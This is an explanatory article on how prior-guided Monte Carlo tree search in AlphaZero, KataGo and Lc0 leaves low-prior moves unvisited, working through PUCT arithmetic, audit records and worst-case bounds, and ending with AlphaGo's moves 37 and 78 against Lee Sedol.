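# Moves a Prior-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search Never Examines

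## How a prior-guided search works and what it records

Game-playing programs use Monte Carlo tree search to choose a move. The program builds a tree of positions that could arise from the current one, estimates how good each position is, and spends most of its effort on the branches that have scored well so far. In the prior-guided version, a neural network first gives every legal move a probability, called its prior, and the program examines moves with high priors sooner than those with low priors. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (for Go) and AlphaZero (for Go, chess and shogi) established the method in 2017. Two open-source programs, KataGo for Go and Leela Chess Zero (usually Lc0) for chess, work on the same principle.

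These programs examine far fewer positions than conventional chess engines because they leave most moves unexamined. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it beat without losing a game in a 100-game match. Stockfish skips moves too, but its basic method, alpha-beta search, drops a branch when another is provably better by Stockfish's own evaluation of positions. Stockfish also uses riskier rules of thumb to skip moves. A prior-guided search has no such proof for a move it skips, because it skips the move when the network gives it a low probability and the search ends before trying it.

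An auditor who arrives after the game has the move played and some record of the search, and wants to know whether the search examined the other legal moves and found them worse or never examined them. There are perhaps thirty such moves in chess and over 300 in Go. The auditor's answer depends on how the search allocates its visits and how much of the record someone kept. "Never" means within the budget for that one decision, since a longer search might have reached the move.

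### One simulation, step by step

The network takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy output is a list of probabilities, one per move. The value output is a single number, v, which estimates the result of the game for the player to move. The original AlphaGo used a separate network for each output. From AlphaGo Zero onwards, one network with two output branches produces both, although people still speak of a policy network and a value network. AlphaZero's policy output for chess covers 4,672 conceivable moves; the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

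A prior predicts how often a move will be searched or played, not its chance of winning. AlphaZero's training pushes the policy output towards the share of visits that the search gave each move in self-play (the program's games against itself), so a prior of 0.02 is roughly a forecast that a search would spend 2% of its visits on that move. *Learning to Play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse Above World Champion Level* (Czech, Willig and colleagues, 2019) describes CrazyAra, a program trained on 569,537 human games, whose priors forecast what human players do. In both cases, an estimate of how the game would go after the move has to come from the value output, which requires the search to reach the resulting position.

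A simulation is one pass of the search down the tree and back. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, divides it into four phases:

1. **Selection.** The program starts at the root, which is the current position, picks the move with the highest score under the rule described below, and repeats this at each following position until it comes to one that the tree does not yet contain.
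2. **Expansion.** It adds that position to the tree, with a branch for every legal move.
3. **Evaluation.** It runs the network once on the new position. The policy output supplies the priors of the new branches and the value output supplies v. If the game has ended there, the rules supply the result instead.
4. **Backup.** It retraces its path to the root. At each move along the way it adds one to the visit count and works v into the average value, reversing the sign at every turn because a gain for one player is a loss for the other.

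One run of the network assigns a prior to every legal move in a position, but a move gets its first value only when a simulation goes through it. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training and AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600. Each simulation adds at most one position to the tree, so a search of that size holds far more priors than values.

### The selection rule

The scoring rule goes by the name PUCT. In the form that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave for AlphaGo Zero, the search picks the move with the highest

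Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

where

- s is a position and a is a legal move from it;
- Q(s,a) is the average value, the mean of the values that simulations through the move have brought back;
- P(s,a) is the prior;
- N(s,a) is the visit count, the number of simulations that have gone through the move;
- total visits is the sum of the visit counts of all moves from s;
- c is a constant that sets how much the second term weighs.

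The second term is an exploration bonus. It grows slowly as the search visits other moves and shrinks each time the search visits the move itself. It is also proportional to the prior, so a move with a prior of 0.30 starts with thirty times the bonus of a move with a prior of 0.01. In principle the search eventually visits every move, but it can run out of budget before it reaches one with a low prior.

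The constant c means little without the scale of Q. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, measures Q from 0 (loss) to 1 (win) in two-player games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) gives its c as 1.25 plus a logarithmic term that hardly matters in a small search but brings the total to about 1.95 after 20,000 visits. In *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), Czech, Korus and Kersting measure Q from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide, so they start c at 2.5.

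An unvisited move has no average, so the program must substitute a number for Q, called the first-play value. Programs set it differently. AlphaGo Zero uses 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, which amounts to an even game. MuZero also uses 0, but on its scale that is a loss. Czech and his co-authors also assume a loss, which is −1 on their scale. Lc0's *Engine parameters* lists a relative setting as the default, which subtracts 0.33 from the evaluation of the parent position on a scale from −1 to 1. An untried move therefore counts as somewhat worse than the position as a whole.

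Whether the search visits a move can depend on the first-play value, even with the same network and position. In an invented example, values run from 0 to 1, c = 1.25 and there have been 100 visits so far. The favourite has a prior of 0.60, 80 visits and an average value of 0.55, which gives it a bonus of 0.09 and a score of 0.64. An unvisited move with a prior of 0.03 has a bonus of 0.375. If the first-play value is a loss, the move scores 0.375 and the search does not choose it. Under a setting like Lc0's, with the parent position at 0.55, the first-play value is 0.385 on this scale and the move scores 0.76, which is higher than the favourite's score.

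A fixed first-play value also affects the search differently depending on whether the game is going well or badly. Under AlphaGo Zero's setting, when every visited move in a lost position averages −0.8, each untried move looks better than all of them and the search spreads out. When the visited moves average +0.8, the untried moves look much worse and the search stays narrow. Whether a move has zero visits therefore depends partly on the search settings, and zeros from two different programs are not directly comparable.

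Within one position, all unvisited moves have the same first-play value and a visit count of zero. Only their priors differ, so the search tries them in order from highest prior to lowest.

During self-play, the programs deliberately disturb that order. AlphaGo Zero replaces each prior at the root with 0.75 times the network's probability plus 0.25 times a random number, called root noise, so that low-prior moves sometimes get a trial. The random numbers for all the moves add up to one, and in Go a few moves usually get most of that total. A move with a prior of 0.001 that draws 0.4 ends up at about 0.10. In self-play records, the number listed as a move's prior may therefore be mostly noise. The noise is for training, and Lc0's documentation describes it as "not normally used during play". Lc0 also changes its priors in ordinary play, using a default "policy temperature" of 1.36 that makes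 them closer together than in the network's raw output.

### Why the most-visited move gets played

When the search budget runs out, AlphaZero in match play chooses the root move with the most visits. The highest average value is a less reliable criterion because an average can rest on a single visit, which makes it a single output of a fallible network. Silver and colleagues argue in the AlphaZero paper that the network's errors tend to cancel when the search averages over a large subtree. A high visit count is harder to reach by luck, because the move must keep scoring highest under the selection rule as its bonus shrinks.

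In both papers by Czech and his co-authors, the program uses average values as well as visit counts to choose its final move, partly so that it switches sooner to the runner-up when that move has the better average. In self-play, AlphaGo Zero draws its first 30 moves at random in proportion to their visit counts, so the move it plays may not be the most-visited one. That move still has at least one visit, since a count of zero gives a probability of zero.

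### What is left to read afterwards

How much an auditor can learn depends on whether they have the printed output, the full tree, or a working copy of the engine and its network.

Printed output is the most common and the thinnest. By default Lc0 shows a single principal variation, the line of play that the search reports as its expected continuation. An option that is off by default prints the visit count, average value and prior of every candidate move. KataGo's documentation includes a more generous sample, the reply to a query about a Go position after a search of 500 visits. The reply lists four moves:

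| Move | Prior | Visits | Length of principal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q5 | 0.893 | 495 | 11 moves |
| D4 | 0.022 | 2 | 2 moves |
| Q16 | 0.0067 | 1 | 1 move |
| D16 | 0.0065 | 1 | 1 move |

The remaining visit is the evaluation of the root itself. With four stones on the board there are 358 legal moves, counting the pass, so 354 are missing from the printout. The four listed priors add up to 0.928, which leaves 0.072 for the rest, an average of about 0.0002 each. Because the search tries unvisited moves in order of prior, none of the missing moves should have a prior above D16's 0.0065, unless noise or a special restriction was in force.

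The list gives less information about its lowest moves than its layout suggests. D4's principal variation contains only D4 and one reply because D4 received two visits, and the only evidence against Q16 is one evaluation. KataGo reports win rates from the perspective set in its configuration file, so a reader without that file cannot rank the moves by win rate. With one optional setting, the list may also include a move that the search never tried. KataGo skips that move because it mirrors another, copies the other move's statistics, and marks the entry as a copy.

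In AlphaGo Zero, the full tree stores a visit count, a total value, an average value and a prior for every legal move in each position the search has expanded. Czech and colleagues point out in the graph-search paper that a position must store the probabilities of all its legal moves even if the search never uses them, and that these take up orders of magnitude more memory than the position's own count and value. The tree therefore still holds an unvisited move's prior, although most printed output shows no trace of the move. The tree has no search evidence about the move's value, and it has nothing on the replies to the move because the search never expanded the position where they would begin.

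AlphaGo Zero starts every new branch with a stored average value of Q = 0, and an unvisited move still has that value when the search stops. A well-searched move in a balanced position may also have an average near 0, so only the visit count shows whether the value came from search.

Someone also has to save the tree before the program discards part of it. After each move, AlphaGo Zero keeps the part of the tree below the move it played, as a start on the next search, and discards the rest, including everything recorded about the rejected moves. The part it keeps retains its old visit counts, so the counts at the next root can exceed the budget for that decision. MuZero removes illegal moves only at the root, so a prior stored deeper in its tree may belong to an illegal move.

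An auditor who has the engine and its network can produce evidence that the original search never gathered. The simplest check is to play the unvisited move and run the network once on the resulting position, which gives the value a first visit would have returned. KataGo also accepts a list of permitted moves, so a user can make it devote an entire search to one neglected candidate, and it can return the raw policy for the whole board with very little computation. A rerun may not rebuild the same tree, however. AlphaGo Zero runs several search threads at once and randomly rotates or reflects each position before evaluating it. By default, KataGo evaluates the root in one of eight orientations chosen at random, so even the priors can shift slightly between runs unless the user asks for the average of all eight.

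## How long a low-prior move waits, worked in numbers

While a move waits for its first visit, its exploration bonus grows and its first-play value changes little. The prior and the search settings are therefore enough to estimate how many simulations the wait will last.

### The first-visit condition

An unvisited move has a visit count of zero, so the divisor in the PUCT formula is 1 and the move's score is

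F + c · P · √N

where F is the first-play value, P is the prior and N is the number of visits the position has had so far. Let α be the highest selection score among the moves already visited. The search tries the new move once

c · P · √N > α − F

which, solved for N, gives

N ≈ ((α − F) / (c · P))²

The bonus has to close the gap α − F. The favourite usually sets α, and after many visits its bonus is small, so the gap is roughly the favourite's average value minus the first-play value. The gap drifts as the averages change, so the result is an estimate. Because of the square, halving the prior or doubling the gap makes the wait about four times as long.

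### AlphaZero's constants

AlphaZero's c has the same form as MuZero's. A copy of AlphaZero's pseudocode, posted by the GitHub user erenon (2018), in *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, computes it as

c = 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652)

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* confirms that MuZero took these constants from AlphaZero. ÚFAL's university lecture slides, *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021), give the same constants and state that no AlphaZero paper discussed the reason for the logarithmic term.

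The size of the gap depends on the scale of the values, and the sources disagree about that scale. The pseudocode gives an unvisited move the value 0. Its scale must run from 0 to 1, because it converts a value from one player to the other by subtracting it from 1, and it has an untrained network return 0.5. An unvisited move therefore counts as a loss. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* describes the 0 as a draw, which would be right on a scale from −1 to 1. In the crazyhouse paper, Czech and colleagues report that the scale caused a lot of confusion, because the AlphaZero papers described the network's output as running from −1 to 1.

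In a level position the favourite averages about 0.5, so the pseudocode's gap is about 0.5. A gap of 0.2 is closer to what a relative setting produces. Lc0's default reduction of 0.33 comes to 0.165 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the favourite's lead over the parent position's average adds a little more. (According to the primer, the reduction also depends on how much of the total prior the visited moves account for, so the assumed value falls as the search works down the list.) With AlphaZero's c, the first visit comes after about this many simulations:

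| Prior | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250 | 1,430 |
| 0.1% | 13,000 | 43,000 |
| 0.01% | 260,000 | 945,000 |

The logarithmic term makes almost no difference in the top row but a large one in the bottom row. Without it, c would stay at 1.25, and a move with a prior of 0.01% and a gap of 0.2 would wait 2.56 million simulations, ten times as long.

Someone reading a finished search will find it more useful to turn the calculation round and work out which priors were too low for a visit. At 800 simulations, AlphaZero's budget in training, c · √N is about 36.5. With a gap of 0.2, moves with a prior under about 0.55% stay unvisited. With the pseudocode's gap of 0.5, the threshold is about 1.4%. If the 0 in the code really were a draw, the gap in a level position would be little more than the favourite's remaining bonus. For a favourite with a prior of 60% and 700 of the 800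 visits, that bonus is 0.03, and the threshold would drop below 0.1%. The threshold therefore changes by a factor of more than ten depending on how the 0 is read.

Some evidence from Go suggests that good moves can have priors below 1%. Cazenave (2024), in *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms*, trained a network on KataGo's self-play games and took 2,000 test positions from games it had not seen. He reports a prior below 1% in 77 of them, or 3.9%. His wording is loose, but he apparently means the prior of the move KataGo played. KataGo's move is not always the best one, and the network was trained to predict KataGo, so the rate is weak evidence about positions unlike those in the training games. Cazenave discards all moves with priors below 1% in the rest of his experiments.

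### How other settings move the threshold

Other programs use very different values of c. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) describes tests with budgets from 16 to 512 evaluations per move, in which a search with c = 0.1 played 400 games against the same search with each of several other constants. The best constant rose with the budget, and at 512 evaluations the strongest alternative won 66% of its games. These results support letting c grow, as AlphaZero's logarithm does, but the paper's later comparisons use only 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. With c = 0.2, 512 evaluations and a gap of 0.2, every move with a prior under about 4.4% would stay unvisited.

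Czech and colleagues changed the condition in two further ways in CrazyAra. They noticed that once the search had found a good move, it almost stopped trying new ones, because it counted every untried move as a loss. They replaced the 1 in the divisor 1 + N(s,a) with a number that starts at 1 and falls towards 0.25 as the search goes on. This makes an unvisited move's bonus up to four times as large, which can cut its wait to a sixteenth, but it makes the search shallower. They also added an option for moves that give check. If a check has a prior below 0.1, the program adds half of the position's highest prior to it and then rescales all the priors. In a record from a program with these options, a low-prior check can have visits that the plain formula would not predict.

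### Positions deeper in the tree

The same condition applies at every position in the tree, with N as the number of visits to that position. Only the root gets the whole budget. A root move that receives 100 of the 800 simulations leads to a position with about 100 visits, where c · √N is about 12.6. With a gap of 0.2, the search tries only replies with a prior above roughly 1.6%.

| Visits to the position | Lowest prior tried, gap of 0.2 | Lowest prior tried, gap of 0.5 |
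|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1% | 13% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| 800 | 0.55% | 1.4% |
| 80,000 | 0.025% | 0.06% |

In match play, AlphaZero reached the 80,000 visits in the last row in about one second. Even in such a search, most positions in the tree have only a handful of visits, so the top rows apply to them. This also affects the values of moves the search does visit. The average value of a root move with ten visits rests on one or two of the opponent's most likely replies, and a refutation with a prior of 3% will not be among them.

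When two unlikely moves come in a row, the search takes much more than twice as long to try the second as the first. Suppose a root move has a prior of 1.6% and an average value 0.1 below the leading score, and its strength depends on a follow-up that also has a prior of 1.6%. The root move gets its first visit after about 100 simulations. The search will not try the follow-up until the root move has about 100 visits, which takes about 58,000 simulations at the root by the formula in the next subsection.

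### What a visit count mixes together

Once a move has some visits, its count depends on its value as well as its prior. The selection rule keeps the scores of visited moves close together, because each visit to the top-scoring move shrinks that move's bonus until another move overtakes it. Take a move with n visits and average value Q. The search has not chosen it again, so its present score, with 1 + n in the divisor, is at most α. When the search last chose the move, its count was n − 1 and the divisor was n, and the score was then the highest of all. If the averages have moved little since, then c · √N · P / (α − Q) lies between n and n + 1, and

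1 + n ≈ c · √N · P / (α − Q)

At 800 simulations, ten visits therefore mean that P / (α − Q) is about 0.3. A move with a 3% prior and a value 0.10 below α fits that, and so does a move with a 15% prior and a value 0.50 below α. A reader who has only the visit counts can't tell whether the network gave a low prior to a move that turned out to be nearly as good as the favourite, or a higher prior to one that the search found to be much worse.

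A reader who also knows the prior can solve for the value. Comparing moves within one position doesn't require c, because c · √N is the same for all of them. The move with the larger (1 + n) / P has the higher average value. This works reasonably well for counts in the dozens but badly for counts of one or two, where rounding outweighs everything else.

Half of the argument does not apply to an unvisited move, because there was no last visit. Zero visits show only that c · P · √N has not exceeded α − F. F is a program setting and carries no information about the move, so this puts an upper bound on the move's prior but does not limit its value. A move that wins by force and a move that loses the queen will both have zero visits if the network gave each a prior of 0.1%.

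Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, reached the same relation from another direction. They asked what the search would be doing if its visit shares were the answer to an optimisation problem, and found that the shares approximately maximise

(average value under the shares) − λ · (distance of the shares from the priors)

with λ = c · √N / (A + N), where A is the number of legal moves. The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The exact solution gives each move the share λ · P / (α − Q), where α is now the number that makes the shares add up to one. Multiplying by A + N gives the rule above, since Grill and colleagues add one to every visit count before computing shares.

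In this formula, λ measures how much the priors still matter. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, λ is about 0.097 after 100 visits, 0.044 after 800 and 0.010 after 80,000. A longer search therefore depends more on the values it has collected and less on the network's priors, but only for moves it has already visited.

The exact solution also gives every move with a positive prior a share above zero, because the distance term would be infinite at zero. But a search can only make whole visits. For a prior of 0.1% and a gap of 0.2, the formula gives about 0.18 of a visit at 800 simulations, and the recorded count is zero.

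The paper proves that a move's real share of the visits differs from its ideal share by at most (A − 1) / (A + N), assuming the ideal shares stay fixed during the search. In the chess example, that allows an error of 29 visits. This bound is too loose to confirm a count of ten, so the decomposition of a small count remains a rule of thumb.

Grill and colleagues argue that the whole-visit problem also harms training, because the network learns from visit counts, which improve on the prior only for moves the search has tried. Some moves, they write, "would require a large simulation budget to be sampled even once". They built a variant of MuZero that uses the exact solution in place of the counts. On the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions, the variant scored far higher than their scaled-down MuZero at 5 simulations per step, and their scores were close from about 24. At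 5 simulations, most of the gain came from training the network on the exact solution.

That supports the argument for small budgets, though it does not isolate the effect of unvisited moves, since the exact solution also removes rounding from the counts of visited ones. The MuZero paper, however, calls it surprising that MuZero learned *Ms. Pac-Man* effectively even with fewer simulations per move than the eight actions the paper counts for that game. So a search that leaves some actions unvisited at every step can still be good enough to learn from.

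### What holds in the limit

Given unlimited simulations, the search tries every move that has a positive prior. Average values cannot rise above 1, while the bonus of an unvisited move grows without limit. Other moves can continue to outscore it only through their own bonuses, which shrink each time those moves are visited. This result applies only to moves that have an entry in the tree, and systems that sample their candidates leave most actions out.

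The MuZero paper makes the stronger claim that in two-player games this family of searches converges to the minimax value, the result with best play by both sides. It cites a proof for UCT, an older selection rule that has no priors and a bonus that grows with the logarithm of the visits. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) agrees that UCT visits every position infinitely often, but shows that it can take enormously long to settle on the best line. The bonus in UCT comes from a statistical bound that assumes independent samples from a fixed source. Coquelin and Munos point out that a move's results in a tree don't meet this assumption, because the search keeps changing which positions it samples below that move.

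One visit may also be far too few. After n visits the bonus is divided by 1 + n, so the next visit requires c · P · √N to exceed (1 + n) times the difference between α and the move's average. A move with a prior of 1% and a gap of 0.2 gets its first visit after about 250 simulations. If the network then evaluates it at 0.2 below α, the second visit comes after about 950. If the network misjudges the new position and evaluates the move at 0.4 below α, the second visit comes after about 3,250. In the graph-search paper, Czech and colleagues found in practice that when the first evaluations of the best move are misleading, PUCT often needs an impractical number of simulations to return to it.

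Their remedy was to have the program leave the best-known line at a random depth, usually near the root, in 1% of simulations and expand an unexplored move there. In crazyhouse at five seconds per move, this gained about 100 Elo points, equivalent to scoring about 64% against the unmodified program. The program still tries unexplored moves in descending order of prior, so those with the lowest priors are still visited last.

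### The worst case

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, work out how long the delay can get. Their example, the D-chain, is a one-player game with two actions at each of D steps. Action 1 continues the game and action 2 ends it. Ending at the first step gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, ending at the second gives 1 − 2/D, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Continuing all D times gives a reward of 1. With D = 20, the rewards for stopping start at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and the only way to get more than 0.95 is to continue all 20 times.

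At each step, stopping pays at least 1/D more than anything the search has yet seen further along. To continue anyway, the search needs a bonus that makes up the difference, which is the first-visit condition again with a gap of 1/D. If the next step needs m visits, the present one needs at least (m / (c · D))² visits, where c now includes the prior. The requirement is squared at every step back towards the root. Squaring over and over gives a double exponential, and the number of simulations before the search first reaches the reward of 1 is at least

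2^(2^k), with k = D − 1 − 2 · log₂(c · D), rounded down

For D = 20 and c = 2, this formula gives 2^256, or about 10^77. Orseau and Munos give a larger figure for the same example, above 10^200. No computer could run either number of steps. A breadth-first search, which goes through the whole tree level by level, would need about a million.

Each action in this example has a prior of one half, so the network is not biased against the right move. The delay comes from averages that look worse the deeper the search goes. A low prior at each step would make c smaller and the wait longer. UCT does worse than PUCT here, with a bound that is a tower of exponentials. Coquelin and Munos gave bounds of this kind for UCT and a variant of it in 2007. Orseau and Munos later repaired an oversight in those proofs and extended the result to PUCT, the rule that AlphaGo, AlphaZero and Lc0 share.

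Orseau and Munos note that because the game is deterministic, a search that never visits a finished game twice would escape the bound. They restore it by assuming a tree that never ends. The chain is also built to mislead, since every intermediate result points away from the goal. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) objects that worst-case bounds of this sort do not explain why UCT succeeds in Go with the few simulations available during a game. That seems right for typical positions. But a sacrifice that looks worse at each step until the decisive move somewhat resembles the chain, and for such a line the guarantee that the search will eventually find it has no practical value.

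### What alpha-beta search can prove

In alpha-beta search, a short proof lets the program drop a branch (an exact cutoff). Suppose White has a move that guarantees an evaluation of +0.3 pawns. The program then examines a second White move, and the first Black reply it tries leads to −1.0. Black can choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most −1.0. That is worse than +0.3 regardless of Black's other replies, so the program skips them.

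The proof depends on the evaluation function and the search depth, so the conclusion may be wrong if the evaluation of −1.0 is wrong or would change two moves later. Given those numbers, however, the skipped replies cannot alter the choice of move. The program did examine the second White move, since it had to find at least one reply that refutes it. With exact cutoffs alone, the program examines at least one reply to every legal move at the root, which a prior-guided search does not guarantee.

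Engines such as Stockfish add rules of thumb called heuristic pruning. Some reduce the search depth for moves that come late in the engine's own ordering, and others drop a branch if the player to move would still be doing well after passing. These rules save a lot of time and are usually right, but they skip moves without proving anything about them, even by the engine's own evaluation. They can keep an engine from finding a winning line for a long time, as may happen to Stockfish on the composed position known as Plaskett's puzzle. Heuristic pruning and PUCT's neglect of low-prior moves both rest on a guess, made in advance, about which moves are worth searching.

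PUCT eventually visits a low-prior move if the search runs long enough, but a pruning rule can exclude the move permanently. CrazyAra had such a rule for a while. When Czech and colleagues were still treating unvisited moves as draws, the search spread too widely, so they removed a move for the rest of the search if its prior was below 0.1% and it had not returned a better value than its parent position. This version played the human crazyhouse champion Justin Tan. At long time controls, the rule caused what they call a major problem, because it had cut the key move that would have defended against a mate threat.

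Czech and colleagues compared the two kinds of search in crazyhouse. They note that Stockfish, given enough computing power, commonly finds forced mates 20 or even 40 half-moves long in under five seconds. Their own search was slower at tactics that did not fit the patterns its network had learned, and they warn that it depends heavily on priors that can have blind spots for critical moves. However, they found it better at long-term plans and sacrifices, since it can follow a promising line much further.

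A prior-guided search can also prove some results. In the later version of CrazyAra, which Czech and colleagues describe in the graph-search paper, the program marks a position as won, lost or drawn once the rules of the game settle it, and passes these results up the tree. When it has proved that a move loses, it sets the move's prior to zero and its value to minus infinity, so the search never returns to it. The earlier version already stopped exploring a position as soon as it found a move that gives checkmate. The other moves there may have zero visits, which is justified because no move can be better than mate. An auditor who finds an unvisited move should therefore check for a proven result in the same position before attributing the lack of visits to a low prior.

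## AlphaGo's moves 37 and 78 against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world Go titles, and won four. AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 and Lee's move 78 in game 4, the only game he won, both became famous. DeepMind gave each move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search examined move 37 and chose it, but appears to have been unprepared for move 78.

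AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players rarely play one as high as the fifth line, where AlphaGo played it. Lee's move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two of the opponent's stones, in a central area that AlphaGo (Black) seemed to control. The professional Gu Li called it a "divine move" that he had not foreseen at all, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), reported in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that commentators found the wedge brilliant and AlphaGo's answer, move 79, a mistake.

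### How AlphaGo searched in 2016

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The later AlphaGo Zero paper describes the version that played Lee as similar in most respects, with larger networks. Some settings had probably changed too, since the 2015 version resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10%, while Wikipedia gives a threshold of 20% for the match against Lee.

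AlphaGo selected moves with a form of PUCT, using c = 5 and values from −1 to 1. The rest of its search differed from AlphaZero's in several ways.

AlphaGo's priors estimated how likely a strong human player was to choose each move. They came from a policy network that DeepMind trained on about 29 million positions from games between strong players on an internet Go server. The match version predicted the human move about 55% of the time. DeepMind also had a second policy network, improved by self-play, which beat the first in more than 80% of games when neither used search. AlphaGo nevertheless played better when its search used priors from the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans choose a wider range of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on the single best one.

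Each average value was an equal mixture of the value network's estimate and an estimate from rollouts, games that a much cruder policy played out to the end. The rollout policy guessed the human move only 24% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. AlphaGo with the mixture won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of the two estimates.

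AlphaGo also added positions to its tree later than AlphaZero, which adds a position on the first visit. AlphaGo waited until the move leading to the position had more than about 40 visits. Until then, each visit to the move stopped at that position and contributed another rollout, and the tree contained no replies to the move. When the position entered the tree, its moves received temporary priors from a fast, pattern-based policy until the policy network's priors were ready.

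In AlphaGo's search, a move could gain early visits because of a placeholder prior that no longer appears in the tree. A move could also be played in rollouts without gaining any visits, because the tree does not record rollout moves.

### Where the figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from

Google wrote in a post at the end of the match that the chance of a human playing move 37 was 1 in 10,000, and that the chance was the same for move 78. DeepMind staff had already given interviews about the games, so both numbers had probably appeared before the post.

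In the documentary film *AlphaGo*, automatically transcribed in Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a member of the DeepMind team recalls checking the program after commentators had agreed that no human would play move 37. The program gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a human player would choose it. That number almost certainly came from the human-trained policy network, since no other part of AlphaGo makes that kind of forecast. Google DeepMind's current page about the program, *AlphaGo*, gives 1 in 10,000 as the move's chance of "being used" and doesn't mention humans, so a reader could mistake it for the chance that AlphaGo would play the move.

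The film also shows the team looking up move 78 after game 4 and finding that AlphaGo gives it a probability of 0.007% for White, or about 1 in 14,000. This fits a report from the time in the Go forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, in which Solomon also took part. A player there recalled an interview in which Hassabis had put the chance at less than 1 in 10,000. The player guessed, very probably rightly, that the number came from the policy network.

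Someone in the film concludes that only one human in 10,000 would have found the wedge, but the number is a forecast of how often players like those in the training games would choose the move. Lee was far stronger than most of them, and he told the team that he had thought it the only move. Silver and colleagues report only how often the network's first choice was correct, not whether moves with a prior of 1 in 10,000 are played about once in 10,000 positions. Both numbers are best read as "very unlikely", with little weight on the difference between them.

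The search may also have used priors that differ from these numbers. Before AlphaGo stored its priors, it adjusted the network's output with a "softmax temperature" of 0.67. A temperature below 1 normally makes likely moves more likely and unlikely moves less likely, which would turn 1 in 10,000 into about 1 in a million. However, Silver and colleagues write the temperature as an exponent on the probabilities, which, taken literally, has the opposite effect and gives about 1 in 500. (Both results leave out the final rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to one.) It is also unclear whether the numbers the team quoted already include this adjustment.

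### How move 37 overcame its prior

AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits at the root, so move 37 must have had many visits. At equal visit counts, a move with a prior of 10% would have had an exploration bonus a thousand times as large as move 37's. Move 37 could overtake such a move only if its average value was higher and stayed higher over many visits. The value network and the rollouts together therefore outweighed the policy network's low prior.

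This reasoning doesn't apply to move 78, because Lee chose that move and would have played it regardless of how many visits AlphaGo had given it.

### When the missing move is the opponent's

A search that skips a good move for its own side at the root may play a worse one, but its value estimates for the moves it did examine are no less accurate. Skipping a strong reply by the opponent, however, makes the program overestimate its own move.

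In a hypothetical example, a Black move has 10,000 visits and an average value of 0.40, which corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. White has one strong reply that would reduce the value to −0.20, or 40%. White will choose that reply, so −0.20 is the move's true value. But one visit to the reply lowers the average by only 0.00006, and ten visits lower it by 0.0006.

An auditor who looks only at the root sees a thoroughly searched move with a steady value of 0.40. The only sign of the problem is one level down, among White's replies, where a move with one visit or none is easy to miss. The inflated value also passes back to earlier positions that lead to the same line, so the omission can influence Black's choices several moves before White plays the reply.

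If AlphaGo neglected the wedge in this way, the error would have affected its evaluation of move 77 and the moves that led up to it, not its evaluation of move 78, which Lee played.

### Explanations of game 4

AlphaGo answered the wedge by playing at K10, diagonally below it. A chart of thinking times cited in the forum discussion shows that AlphaGo took about a minute, as usual. According to Wikipedia, AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 70% at move 79. The estimate fell sharply at move 87. AlphaGo then played a series of very bad moves and resigned after move 180.

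David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, blamed AlphaGo's poor play at moves 79 to 87 on pruning. According to Wikipedia's summary of his view, a Monte Carlo tree search prunes lines that seem less relevant, so it can miss one very specific line that matters. He acknowledged that no analysis of AlphaGo's play at those moves was available yet.

Silver and colleagues state that AlphaGo did not use progressive widening, a method that restricts the search to a short list of moves and lengthens the list over time. Every legal move therefore remained available, at least in principle, so it is not quite accurate to say that AlphaGo pruned moves.

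The timing is a more serious difficulty. Neglect of move 78 could explain why AlphaGo allowed the wedge, but not why it answered badly, because by move 79 it was searching from a position that already contained the wedge. If neglect also explains the bad answer, the search must have neglected something later, such as a better reply for Black or one of White's follow-ups.

Hassabis's comments during the match suggest that AlphaGo misjudged the position after the wedge. In a tweet quoted on the forum, he wrote that the mistake was at move 79 and that AlphaGo's assessment changed only around move 87. In another, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo* (2016), he wrote that Lee had "pressured" the program into a mistake.

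The DeepMind team had expected something of the kind. In the film, its members discuss what they call delusions, in which AlphaGo treats a dead group of stones as alive or a live group as dead. Fan Hui had found a serious weakness while helping them prepare, and the team concluded that it could not fully repair such problems before the match. (Later Go programs have blind spots too, and researchers have studied KataGo's in much more detail.)

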